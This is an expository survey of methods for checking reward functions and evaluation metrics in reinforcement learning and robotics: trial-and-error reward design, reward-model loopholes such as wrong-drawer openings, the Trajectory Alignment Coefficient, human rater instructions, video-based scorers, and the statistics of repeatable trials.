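Many designers write a reward, train a controller with it, watch what the controller does, adjust the reward and try again. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way.

A reward tuned by trial and error may suit one algorithm, at one setting and one length of training. If the designers use that reward to compare algorithms, the one they tuned it with has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to tune hints that they keep separate from the true reward. They may also revise the true reward if watching the controller has changed their minds about what the task requires, but not simply to help the algorithm learn.

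In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward for a simple simulated task.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Rewarding only the steps without hunger, with one point each, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of participants added other rewards as hints.

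Fifty-three per cent of participants submitted a reward that was maximised by the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were close together, and failed when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit they saw in 83 per cent of participants, who judged how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over a run.

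One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These numbers look reasonable, but the best behaviour under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. Scoring two trajectories by hand would have revealed the problem. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the furthest they can be on the smaller grid:

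- An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and earns about 0.3 × 200 = 60 points.
- An agent that walks to the food earns 2.7 points on the way and 10 by eating for ten steps. It then loses 9 by walking back hungry and thirsty, and earns 0.3 by drinking. That makes 4 points in 29 steps, or about 28 points in 200 steps.

The second calculation is generous, because the agent will often get thirsty before it has eaten for ten steps.

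Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the participant had tried and rejected did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent about 138,000 steps without hunger under the rejected reward and about 1,000 under the final one.

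But the participants tried only about four rewards each, and someone who picked one of four at random would miss the best one for any given algorithm 75 per cent of the time. The 68 per cent therefore shows that participants' choices often failed to carry over to another algorithm, but not that tuning led them to choose worse than chance.

Their computer experiments give stronger evidence. They trained agents with 5196 different rewards, using one algorithm with different discount factors or learning rates, and for each setting ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true task. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they compared four algorithms using 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

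Each result was an average over only ten agents, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement. But Booth and colleagues retested the most extreme cases with 1000 more runs each, and the differences remained. One reward produced at least 86,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and at most about 20,000 at 0.99. These results all come from one toy task, so the size of the effect may differ for a robot or a car. Like Knox, Booth and colleagues advise keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the one that helps the algorithm learn.

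### Choosing comparisons that can fail

Automated reward design has made these tests more useful, because a language model can write more reward functions than it is practical to train with. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes a system called CARD that keeps successful and failed trajectories from earlier rounds. If a new reward doesn't score the successes above the failures, CARD rejects it without training.

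The test is only useful if the pairs are hard enough. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tried a similar check on robot-arm tasks, requiring each new reward to score an expert controller above a random one. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, and a matched search without the check did about as well. Almost any sensible reward will pass such an easy comparison.

The same researchers also scripted two controllers by hand for HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned at least 75 per cent of the reward needed for success, which was comparable to the best learned controllers. This showed that the benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling were at fault, not just the training.

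A bad trajectory can cause trouble even when it scores below a good one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a neural network that scores a robot's camera images against a written instruction. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. Robometer ranked the outcomes correctly on average, giving 0.64 to successful runs and 0.61 to runs that opened the wrong drawer. After training on these scores, the robot opened the right drawer 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also opened the wrong one 10.9 points more often.

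This happened because most of the robot's early runs opened neither drawer properly and scored only about 0.18. Replacing one of these runs with either kind of opening raised the average score. Luo and colleagues show that when training changes a controller only slightly, the share of runs with outcome c grows if this difference is positive:

mean score of runs with outcome c − mean score of all runs

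For the wrong drawer, the difference was 0.29 (0.61 − 0.32). A designer should therefore compare a bad trajectory with the controller's current behaviour as well as with the intended behaviour.

Sometimes the bad outcome replaces only one kind of run, and its score should be compared with that kind alone. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but chose between two cubes by their position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaced stacking the right one. In one arrangement, the wrong stacks scored higher than the right ones (0.67 against 0.55), and training raised their share from 20 to 69 per cent. In two other arrangements, Luo and colleagues predicted no increase, and the wrong stacks disappeared.

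Their predictions were right in all nine studies, and they made seven of the nine before training. The check needs 120 to 512 runs of the untrained controller, compared with 5040 runs for a single round of training. Its main limits are that the nine studies cover only two tasks and that someone has to name the bad outcome in advance so it can be counted.

Luo and colleagues then corrected the score by a method similar to removing only the bad part of a trajectory. After each simulated run, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, made new images and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer now scored 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all runs. Training on the corrected score raised the success rate by 14.1 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures.

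## Comparing a metric with human judgement

Hand-written trajectories make a good test of a metric when everyone would rank them the same way, as with a crash and a parked car. Many pairs have no agreed order. For example, one humanoid may walk 8 metres with a limp while another walks 7 metres smoothly, and the designer may not know which the robot's users would prefer. Designers usually handle this by showing people pairs of recorded runs, asking which run in each pair is better, and counting how often the metric ranks the pair the same way they do.

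### Counting agreement

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns this count into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 that compares two rankings and allows for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the metric put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
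- X₀ is the number that only the metric ties.
- Y₀ is the number that only the person ties.

The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings match completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The paper applies it to reward functions, but it works for any metric that scores a run.

Suppose a person compares ten pairs of runs and has a preference in every one. The metric gives the same order in seven pairs, the opposite order in two, and equal scores in the last. The coefficient is then (7 − 2)/√(10 × 9) = 5/√90, or about 0.53. If the metric had ordered the tied pair correctly, the coefficient would be 0.6, and if it had ordered it wrongly, 0.4. A tie therefore lowers the coefficient less than a mistake does. The formula excludes pairs that both the person and the metric tie. If the metric gives every run the same score, the formula becomes 0/0 and the coefficient is undefined.

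A metric with many decimal places rarely produces ties, so a difference of a thousandth of a point counts as much as a difference of a hundred points. Designers may want to round the scores before comparing them with human judgements.

The paper proves that, for runs of unlimited length, doubling a reward or adding potential-based hints leaves the coefficient unchanged. The result for hints requires the starting states of both runs in a pair to come from the same distribution, which is a good reason to show people runs that start alike.

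The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, however much is at stake. The paper computes it for the four options in Knox's example: arriving, staying parked, crashing, and a gamble that crashes on 10 per cent of trips. A reward that ranks the gamble above staying parked but gets the other five pairs right scores 0.67, even though its one mistake would put a dangerous car on the road. A high coefficient therefore doesn't remove the need for a short list of pairs that the metric must never get wrong.

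The coefficient can reveal a loophole only if at least one of the runs contains it. The researchers recommend runs that differ visibly in behaviour, and took theirs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores. They computed the coefficient for 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared the results with those from 1,200 runs. With 12 runs the average correlation was 0.83, so about one in twelve pairs of reward functions changed order. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 runs and 0.98 with 100. These figures come from one small grid task. The researchers also used the task's true metric to sort the runs into low, medium and high, and a designer in doubt about the metric does not have it.

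### Whether the coefficient helps designers

The same researchers asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst task described earlier. Participants had to pick the reward function that better fitted an "expert's" ranking of 12 runs. Each participant worked in three conditions, with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient as well, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

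| Information given | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, and they exclude the time an expert would need to rank the runs. The researchers computed the ranking from the number of steps without hunger instead of asking an expert, so the study tests whether the coefficient helps people follow a given ranking. It gives no evidence about the quality of human rankings.

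The paired rewards also differed fairly sharply in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two. A designer choosing between two decent rewards might get less help.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real human judgements and a harder task. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return that their weights gave to each run, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

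Controllers trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts when participants had the coefficient and 20 per cent when they did not. The difference was just significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The second group's average and standard error are consistent with one of its five members designing a reward that always worked and the other four designing rewards that never did. One more member with a working reward would have closed much of the gap. Participants with the coefficient reported about 30 per cent less workload but adjusted the weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

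### Learning a reward from the comparisons

All that adjusting led Muslimani and colleagues to have a program find the weights. Learning algorithms usually improve a reward model through many small changes, and most small changes leave the coefficient exactly where it was, because it moves only when a pair changes order. The researchers therefore replaced the count with a smooth curve, which they call Soft-TAC:

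average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient if there are no ties.

The standard method, cross-entropy, keeps increasing the penalty for a wrongly ordered pair as the gap in returns widens, so a few mislabelled pairs can strongly affect the result. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of runs by lap time and used each method to learn how much weight to put on forward progress. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC 7.0, and cars trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy. But because its penalty levels off, Soft-TAC may treat correct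 labels as noise and never learn from them if the model starts out badly wrong about a rare event such as a crash.

Elsewhere the gains were small or uncertain. In Lunar Lander, controllers trained on Soft-TAC rewards succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts and those trained on cross-entropy rewards in 50 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. On the Hopper, the average return was 1011 with Soft-TAC rewards and 991 with cross-entropy rewards, compared with 2540 for controllers trained on the original reward. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode scores 1000, so these returns do not show that either method taught it to hop.

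### Models that judge robot videos

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so researchers also use models such as Robometer to score videos of robots. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tests three others on RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run unidentified controllers on real robots and give each run a score from 0 to 100. ReWind learned from successful demonstrations and artificially spoiled copies of them. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to score the frames. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained to predict progress.

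The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs the same way as the human evaluators when the task was picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52 and 62 per cent for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50 per cent. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it would be about 0.5 for picking and placing and between 0.04 and 0.24 for tool use.

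The errors tended to favour the robot. In one video, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl, and all three models kept raising their scores as the lid neared the table. In another, two of the models kept raising their scores while a robot spilled nuts around a plate.

Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Laboratories mostly publish successful demonstrations and discard failures, so the data contain many examples of progress and few of the ways it goes wrong. Shuffling or perturbing a successful video does not produce the mistakes that a robot makes when it reacts to its own errors. To test this explanation, the researchers added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8 per cent on the simpler tasks, and adding a score for every frame improved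 it by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use.

This shows that examples of failure help, but the evidence for the proposed cause of the disagreement is weaker, because nobody retrained a model on failures and the examples came from the same benchmark tasks as the test. Two features of the comparison may also have contributed. Any difference between two human scores counted as a preference, so some pairs may have been close to ties, perhaps more often on hard tasks where most runs fail. The researchers also added up each model's scores over all the frames, so a slow run could outscore a quick one by lasting longer.

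### Video ratings beside simulator measurements

A simulator records which feet touch the ground and when, so researchers can compare a rating based on video with a measurement of the same run. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, did this for a system in which language models write reward functions, watch the resulting behaviour and revise the code. They compared ROOT with five earlier systems on seven tasks. Three video-language models rated each controller from 1 to 5 for posture and limb coordination, and a program scored it from the simulator's data. Some of the results diverge sharply:

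| Task | System | Video rating | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Four-legged robot, trot | Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Four-legged robot, trot | LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Ant, sideways crawl | ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Ant, sideways crawl | Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Half-Cheetah, fastest run | Text2Reward | 4.11 | 7.08 |
| Half-Cheetah, fastest run | Eureka | 4.11 | 1.79 |

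For the Half-Cheetah, the simulator score is average speed multiplied by average survival. The instruction was to run as fast as possible, yet raters gave the same rating to two controllers whose scores differed fourfold. This happened because the rating form covered posture and coordination but not speed.

The trot results are harder to interpret. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude from LAPP's scores that video ratings alone cannot establish correct coordination. But the simulator score for trotting is the product of survival, speed tracking, foot coordination and smoothness, so one low factor makes the whole score low. A robot with a perfect trot at the wrong speed would look good on video and score badly in the simulator. Reporting the four factors separately would show whether the video models or the formula caused the gap.

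The two measures also order the systems more similarly than the table suggests. On the trot, the six systems form 15 pairs. The ratings and the simulator scores put 11 of these pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, and the ratings tie the other three, which gives a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation is this high because it ignores the size of the gaps. For example, Language2Reward is just below ROOT in one column and 77 points below it in the other.

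Human raters compared ROOT with other systems on three tasks and preferred it in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Sadikoglu and colleagues note that raters preferred ROOT even on the two Ant tasks, where another system had a higher simulator score, and suggest that foot contacts do not fully capture what people look for. The evidence for this is weak because they pooled the comparisons across rivals. On each Ant task, only one of the five rivals had a higher simulator score than ROOT, so raters' preferences could have matched the simulator scores in every comparison and still favoured ROOT overall.

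The video ratings are not fully independent either. The rating models received facts from the simulator about falls and flips, and their descriptions had to agree with those facts. ROOT had also used comments from another video-language model to revise its rewards and pick its final controller, so it may have learned what such models rate highly.

### Raters follow instructions

People who compare clips for research usually receive written rules, and these rules are a metric. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots from comparisons of one- to two-second clips. For the Hopper, they told raters that the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, with height only as a tiebreaker. Raters could answer "tie" or "can't tell", and had to judge only what happened in the clip.

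For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics. In the Hopper task, the goal was distance, but workers were told to rank a robot that jumps normally above one that is unstable or about to fall. The instructions for the two-legged Walker were more explicit, stating that a robot that walks abnormally or is about to fall is the worse choice "even if the distance traveled is greater". Distance decides the choice only when both robots walk normally or both walk abnormally.

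Suppose one clip shows a Hopper diving a metre to the right and another shows it hopping half a metre and staying upright. A rater following the 2017 instructions must choose the dive, especially if the clip ends before the robot lands, while a rater following the 2024 instructions must choose the hop. A plain distance metric would match the first rater's choice but not the second's, only because their instructions differ.

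The instructions given to raters can also affect training. In the Ant task, Christiano and colleagues told raters to look first for a robot standing upright. The resulting controller scored better on the task's original reward than one trained on labels computed from that reward. The researchers think the emphasis on standing acted as a useful hint.

Some instructions to raters leave so little to judgement that a program could apply them. For two of their driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues told workers to compare cars in a strict order of priority: first whether each car reached the end, left the road or collided, then average speed if the cars differed by more than 3 metres per second, and then time spent in the right lane. If a designer builds a metric from the same list, its agreement with the raters mostly confirms that the raters followed the instructions.

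High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that their labels reflect what users want. On a left-turn task, Yuan and colleagues first gave workers a description, then added five worked examples, and finally discarded the labels of workers who did poorly on a set the researchers had labelled themselves. Agreement with the researchers' labels rose at each stage and reached 98 per cent. The workers had learned to apply the researchers' idea of good driving, which might differ from a passenger's.

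A designer can make the check more independent by telling raters what the robot is for without giving them rules for ranking. The raters' answers will probably vary more, but some of that variation shows what people want. Whichever method the designer uses, any report of the result should include the raters' instructions alongside the coefficient.

### When raters disagree

When raters disagree, no metric can agree fully with all of them. Suppose two raters have a preference in every pair but disagree on 20 per cent of the pairs. A metric that always matches one rater agrees with the other on 80 per cent, so its average agreement is 90 per cent and its average coefficient is 0.8. No metric can have a higher average. A coefficient of 0.7 would therefore be close to the best possible, but it would be mediocre if the raters always agreed. Having several people judge some of the same pairs shows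 what the limit is.

Raters may disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ, and the two cases need different treatment. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answered at random 10 per cent of the time, and suspected that inconsistency between contractors had hurt their results on some video games. Treating disagreement as random error makes sense when raters are careless. But if some passengers want a fast car and others want a gentle one, treating the smaller group's answers as noise hides a choice between the groups that someone ought to make openly. For the Hopper, Muslimani and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the six or seven raters, which keeps such differences visible. Their Lunar Lander preferences came from one person, so they contain no information about how much people differ.

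A vague question can produce at least as much agreement as a precise one. Yuan and colleagues asked five people which of three simulated walkers looked most human and which looked least human. All five picked the intended walker as most human, and four picked the intended one as least human. This was an easy case, though, because the three walkers had very different settings.

### What a video does not show

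Two runs can look identical while one overheats a motor or presses hard enough to crack a glass. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their robots' original rewards because raters cannot see torque, so a reward that included it would not represent their preferences. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, told workers that the Hopper should go far "while minimizing energy costs", but gave them no way to judge energy from the clip.

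Tian and colleagues consider the objection that video-based reward models fail because they lack force, touch, sound and temperature signals. They reply that human evaluators can judge the same behaviour accurately without them. This is a fair answer to why the models disagree with people, but it does not address damage that people miss too. The human ranking is the standard of comparison, so a model that overlooked the same damage would agree with it perfectly.

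The coefficient can be lower because a metric detects differences that people cannot see. If a rater calls two runs equal but the metric separates them by torque, the pair adds to Y₀ and lowers the coefficient. In the ten-pair example, the coefficient is 0.53 whether the one tie comes from the rater alone or from the metric alone. Before changing the metric, the designer should look at the pairs that only the rater tied, since the difference in torque may be real and important.

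Sensors can measure some of what human raters cannot see. When Sadikoglu and colleagues tested a trotting controller on a real four-legged robot, they recorded foot forces and joint angles and used these to calculate how abruptly the robot moved and how regularly it stepped. They did not measure torque or power, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about energy use from joint speed alone. The designer needs instruments to measure force, heat and energy, with limits set by someone who knows the hardware, and can leave raters to judge what they can see.

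## Checking that a score is repeatable

A metric can measure what its designer wants and still be useless if the same controller scores well one day and badly the next. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested this on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. In twelve cases, Cowling ran the same trained controller twice on the same ten arrangements of balls. The number of successes differed by an average of 2 out of 10. Of the 120 repeated attempts, 40 had a different outcome the second time, compared with about 44 expected if outcomes were independent and random at the controller's average success rate. One success on a particular arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the controller can handle it reliably.

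### Episodes, seeds and test setups

Some of the variation in a score comes from differences between episodes of one controller, some from the training seed, and some from the test setup, which includes the lighting, the cameras, the simulator and the person keeping score. Running more episodes reduces only the first kind. If a researcher trains S controllers with different seeds and tests each for E episodes, the variance of the algorithm's average score is roughly:

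V(seed) / S + V(episode) / (S × E)

Suppose an algorithm's controllers succeed half the time on average, but their true success rates vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Testing one controller for 100 episodes estimates the algorithm's average with a standard deviation of about 20 points, and another thousand episodes would barely help. Testing ten controllers from different seeds for 10 episodes each reduces that standard deviation to about 8 points. Comparing algorithms therefore requires controllers from several seeds, although someone choosing a finished controller can ignore the other seeds.

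Cowling trained the SmolVLA controller four times on the same 50 demonstrations, changing only the seed. The four controllers succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of their ten episodes. This variance is about three times what chance alone would produce, partly because some of the controllers often never started moving. When Cowling used 200 demonstrations, the four controllers failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 episodes. For another controller, ACT, the results differed between seeds no more than chance would explain, but ten episodes per seed could reveal only a very large difference.

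Changes in the test setup can be harder to notice. In one case, a working controller stopped working because Kress-Gazit and colleagues had reorganised their laboratory. Cowling found that one set of controllers started moving in 2 of 50 episodes in a dim room and 16 of 50 in a bright one. Scorers also make mistakes. Cowling checked the score sheet against the recordings and found that 27 of 1,340 entries were wrong. Correcting them reduced the total successes from 473 to 463.

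A real test bench can also change during testing. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports that some objects wore out during its tests, and that at one station the front camera was misaligned for every controller except one. Each task ran at a single station, so the results can't show whether the scores would hold at another.

Simulators are easier to control, but using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same test. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that RoboTwin, a simulated manipulation benchmark, can place clutter differently under the same seed depending on how many episodes have already run. RoboTwin can also give the robot a different instruction for the same scene. Researchers should therefore save the scene and instruction from each episode and check that they match across controllers.

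*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and real tasks, tested three controllers on three graphics cards of the same model. In each category of task, the standard deviation of the success rate between cards was at most 1.1 percentage points. That maximum is weak evidence of repeatability because it comes from a controller that succeeded in only 4.6 per cent of such tasks on the main leaderboard, and controllers that nearly always fail will score about the same on any card.

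A reader also needs to know which variation a published "±" covers. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) gives a standard deviation over three runs of the same trained controller on the same set of test configurations. This deviation therefore doesn't include variation between training seeds, as the benchmark's description makes clear.

### Setting the pass marks first

Researchers who choose a pass mark after seeing the results can almost always find one that their metric meets. In October 2026, Zhang avoided this in *Beyond Task Reward* by fixing a set of checks and their pass marks before running them.

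The new metric rates a robot's body by the best score it can reach when driven by a simple rhythm that uses no sensors. It measures how much of the robot's ability remains without a sophisticated controller. Some researchers use a program to design a robot's body and controller together, and judge the pair by the reward it earns. Two of Zhang's walking robots earned almost the same reward, 10.58 and 10.60. When Zhang replaced their trained controllers with a rhythm of this kind, the first robot scored 5.93 and the second scored 2.12.

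The robots consist of soft and rigid blocks, some of which are actuators that lengthen and shorten. At time t, the rhythm sets the length of actuator i to:

aᵢ(t) = c + α sin(2πft + kₓxᵢ + kᵧyᵢ + φ₀)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ give the actuator's position in the body, and c and α are fixed. A program tries 48 random combinations of the other four numbers (f, kₓ, kᵧ and φ₀) and keeps the best result. Zhang repeated this search three times for each body and averaged the results. The tasks were walking on flat ground, carrying a box and going down stairs.

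**Invariance** means that a change with no bearing on the robot's ability does not change the score. Zhang's first rhythm timed each actuator by its number in the software's list. Renumbering the actuators of an unchanged robot altered the commanded lengths by up to 0.98, almost the whole permitted range of 0.6 to 1.6. Timing each actuator by its position solved the problem entirely, because renumbering an actuator does not move it. A driving metric could be checked in a similar way by listing the other cars in a different order and confirming that the score stays the same.

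**Reliability** here means that repeated searches give the same body about the same score. Zhang measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between bodies:

ICC ≈ V(body) / (V(body) + V(restart))

A value of 1 means that restarting the search changes nothing, and 0 means that the differences between bodies are all noise. Zhang required at least 0.80.

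**Convergence** means that a longer search would give much the same answer. Some increase in score is expected, because the best of 96 attempts will usually beat the best of 48. Zhang therefore checked whether doubling the search raised the median score by less than 5 per cent of the range between bodies and kept the bodies in nearly the same order. The last row of the table also shows whether two reasonable versions of the rhythm rank the bodies similarly.

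| Check | Pass mark | Walking | Carrying | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, averaged score | at least 0.80 | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Rise in median score with double the search | under 5% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Rank correlation, single and double search | at least 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Rank correlation, two versions of the rhythm | at least 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

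The reliability figures in the table fit an average of five searches, but Zhang describes three. Zhang gives the correlations for a single search, ρ, as 0.916, 0.813 and 0.932. For an average of k searches, the correlation should be kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With three searches, the figures would be about 0.97, 0.93 and 0.98, so the metric passes either way.

An intraclass correlation also depends on which bodies are in the test. If the variance between bodies is 9 and the variance between restarts is 1, the correlation is 0.9. If the bodies are more similar, with a variance of 1, the same restart variance gives a correlation of 0.5. A metric that easily separates good robots from bad ones may therefore be unable to distinguish the best few from each other.

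Zhang's figures cover only restarts of the search in a simulator with fixed friction and stiffness, so they give no evidence that a physical copy of the robot would score the same.

The convergence check is worth applying to ordinary rewards too. Zhang trained eight walking robots for different lengths of time, and their median reward rose from 4.36 after 300,000 steps to 9.26 after 1.2 million. In the main study, training lasted 600,000 steps. When Zhang retrained one robot from a later experiment for twice as long, its reward fell from 9.05 to 2.02.

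Zhang also checked whether the metric distinguishes between bodies, since one that gave every body the same score would be stable but useless. Among walking robots in the middle tenth by reward, the rewards differed by at most 0.34, while the new scores differed by up to 2.76.

### The check that failed

On the walking task, the two versions of the rhythm had a rank correlation of 0.41, well short of 0.70. The second version differed only in ignoring how high each actuator was in the body. Restart noise probably can't explain this low correlation, since repeated searches with the main version agreed closely.

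Scores from the older rhythm, which set each actuator's timing by its number, had correlations of only 0.50, 0.53 and 0.63 with scores from the new one on the three tasks. The older rhythm also reversed the order of the two robots with nearly equal rewards, giving 1.66 to the first and 2.06 to the second. Adding a second, faster wave to the rhythm made much less difference, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92.

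Zhang concluded that such a score means little unless the researcher states which family of rhythms produced it, and recommended reporting scores for several families. This claim is weaker than one about the body alone, but the results support it. Without a pass mark set in advance, it would have been easy to describe 0.41 as moderate agreement and keep the stronger claim.

### Spread and worst cases

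Chan, Fishman and colleagues made an earlier attempt to standardise such checks in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They measured variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a finished controller, and calculated both the spread and the worst-case performance for each.

The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, measures spread. Conditional value at risk, the average of the results below some cut-off such as the worst tenth, measures the worst case. Suppose nine training runs of one algorithm end with a return of 1000 and the tenth ends with 0, while five runs of a second algorithm end at 850 and five at 950. Both average 900. The interquartile range is 0 for the first and 100 for the second, so the first looks steadier. But the worst tenth averages 0 for the first and 850 for the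 second.

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on a set of simulated robots that included the Walker and the Half-Cheetah. SAC and TD3 had the best median returns, which were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but after training both ranked fairly low for consistency between episodes.

Robot researchers now tend to report simpler figures. For most controllers, *RoboDojo* uses three training seeds, with 50 simulated trials per task for each seed, and reports the mean and standard deviation. On real robots it uses one seed and ten trials per task. Three seeds are too few to estimate the worst tenth of training runs, which is a practical reason for leaving that figure out. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that most robot studies still summarise 20 to 30 real trials with an average. More careful studies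 add confidence intervals and statistical tests.

### How many trials a comparison needs

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 experiments. For success rates, Cowling used the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well with few trials. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, the interval is:

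(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 successes in 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 80 successes in 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A controller that fails half the time can still succeed in eight out of ten trials. Running ten times as many trials narrows the confidence interval only to about a third of its width.

Comparing two controllers takes more trials, because both results are uncertain. Cowling calculated that with ten episodes each, two controllers must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A standard approximation gives the number of trials per controller needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none:

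n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | Trials per controller |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | about 36 |
| 80% and 60% | about 78 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |

Many published differences between robot controllers are no more than 10 points, and few researchers run 290 trials on a real robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two controllers on a pancake task. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and the second in 11 of 17, and they estimated an 11 per cent probability that the second was actually better. Ten times as many runs at the same success rates would have shown clearly that the first was better.

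Running more trials on the tasks whose results vary most helps make a score repeatable. *JustRUA* (2026), which tested the language model GPT-6 as a robot controller, ran a set of tasks eight times and identified 23 on which the model had both succeeded and failed. It then ran those 23 tasks on four layouts each and the others on one. The resulting score varied less than the score from running every task three times, and required 111 episodes instead of 126.

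These calculations assume the trials are independent. Zhang's robots came from evolutionary searches in which each new body was a modified copy of an earlier one, so Zhang counted each search as one observation rather than 60. An interval can also leave out a source of variation. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) measured how controllers coped with several disturbances at once. It found a net effect of −7 percentage points for one controller, with an interval from −13.5 to −0.5. When the researchers ran the same controller again with new random choices of action, the effect shrank to −3 points.

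### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

If researchers keep running trials until one controller looks clearly better, an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms, because a gap could appear by luck at each check. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called N-SCORE that lets researchers check after every pair of trials without this problem.

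The test keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials it updates the total:

new X = X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

The new controller's score is r₁ and the old one's is r₀, both between 0 and 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, can depend only on earlier trials. If the new controller is no better than the old one, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The researchers can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and declare the new controller better, with at most that risk of a false alarm.

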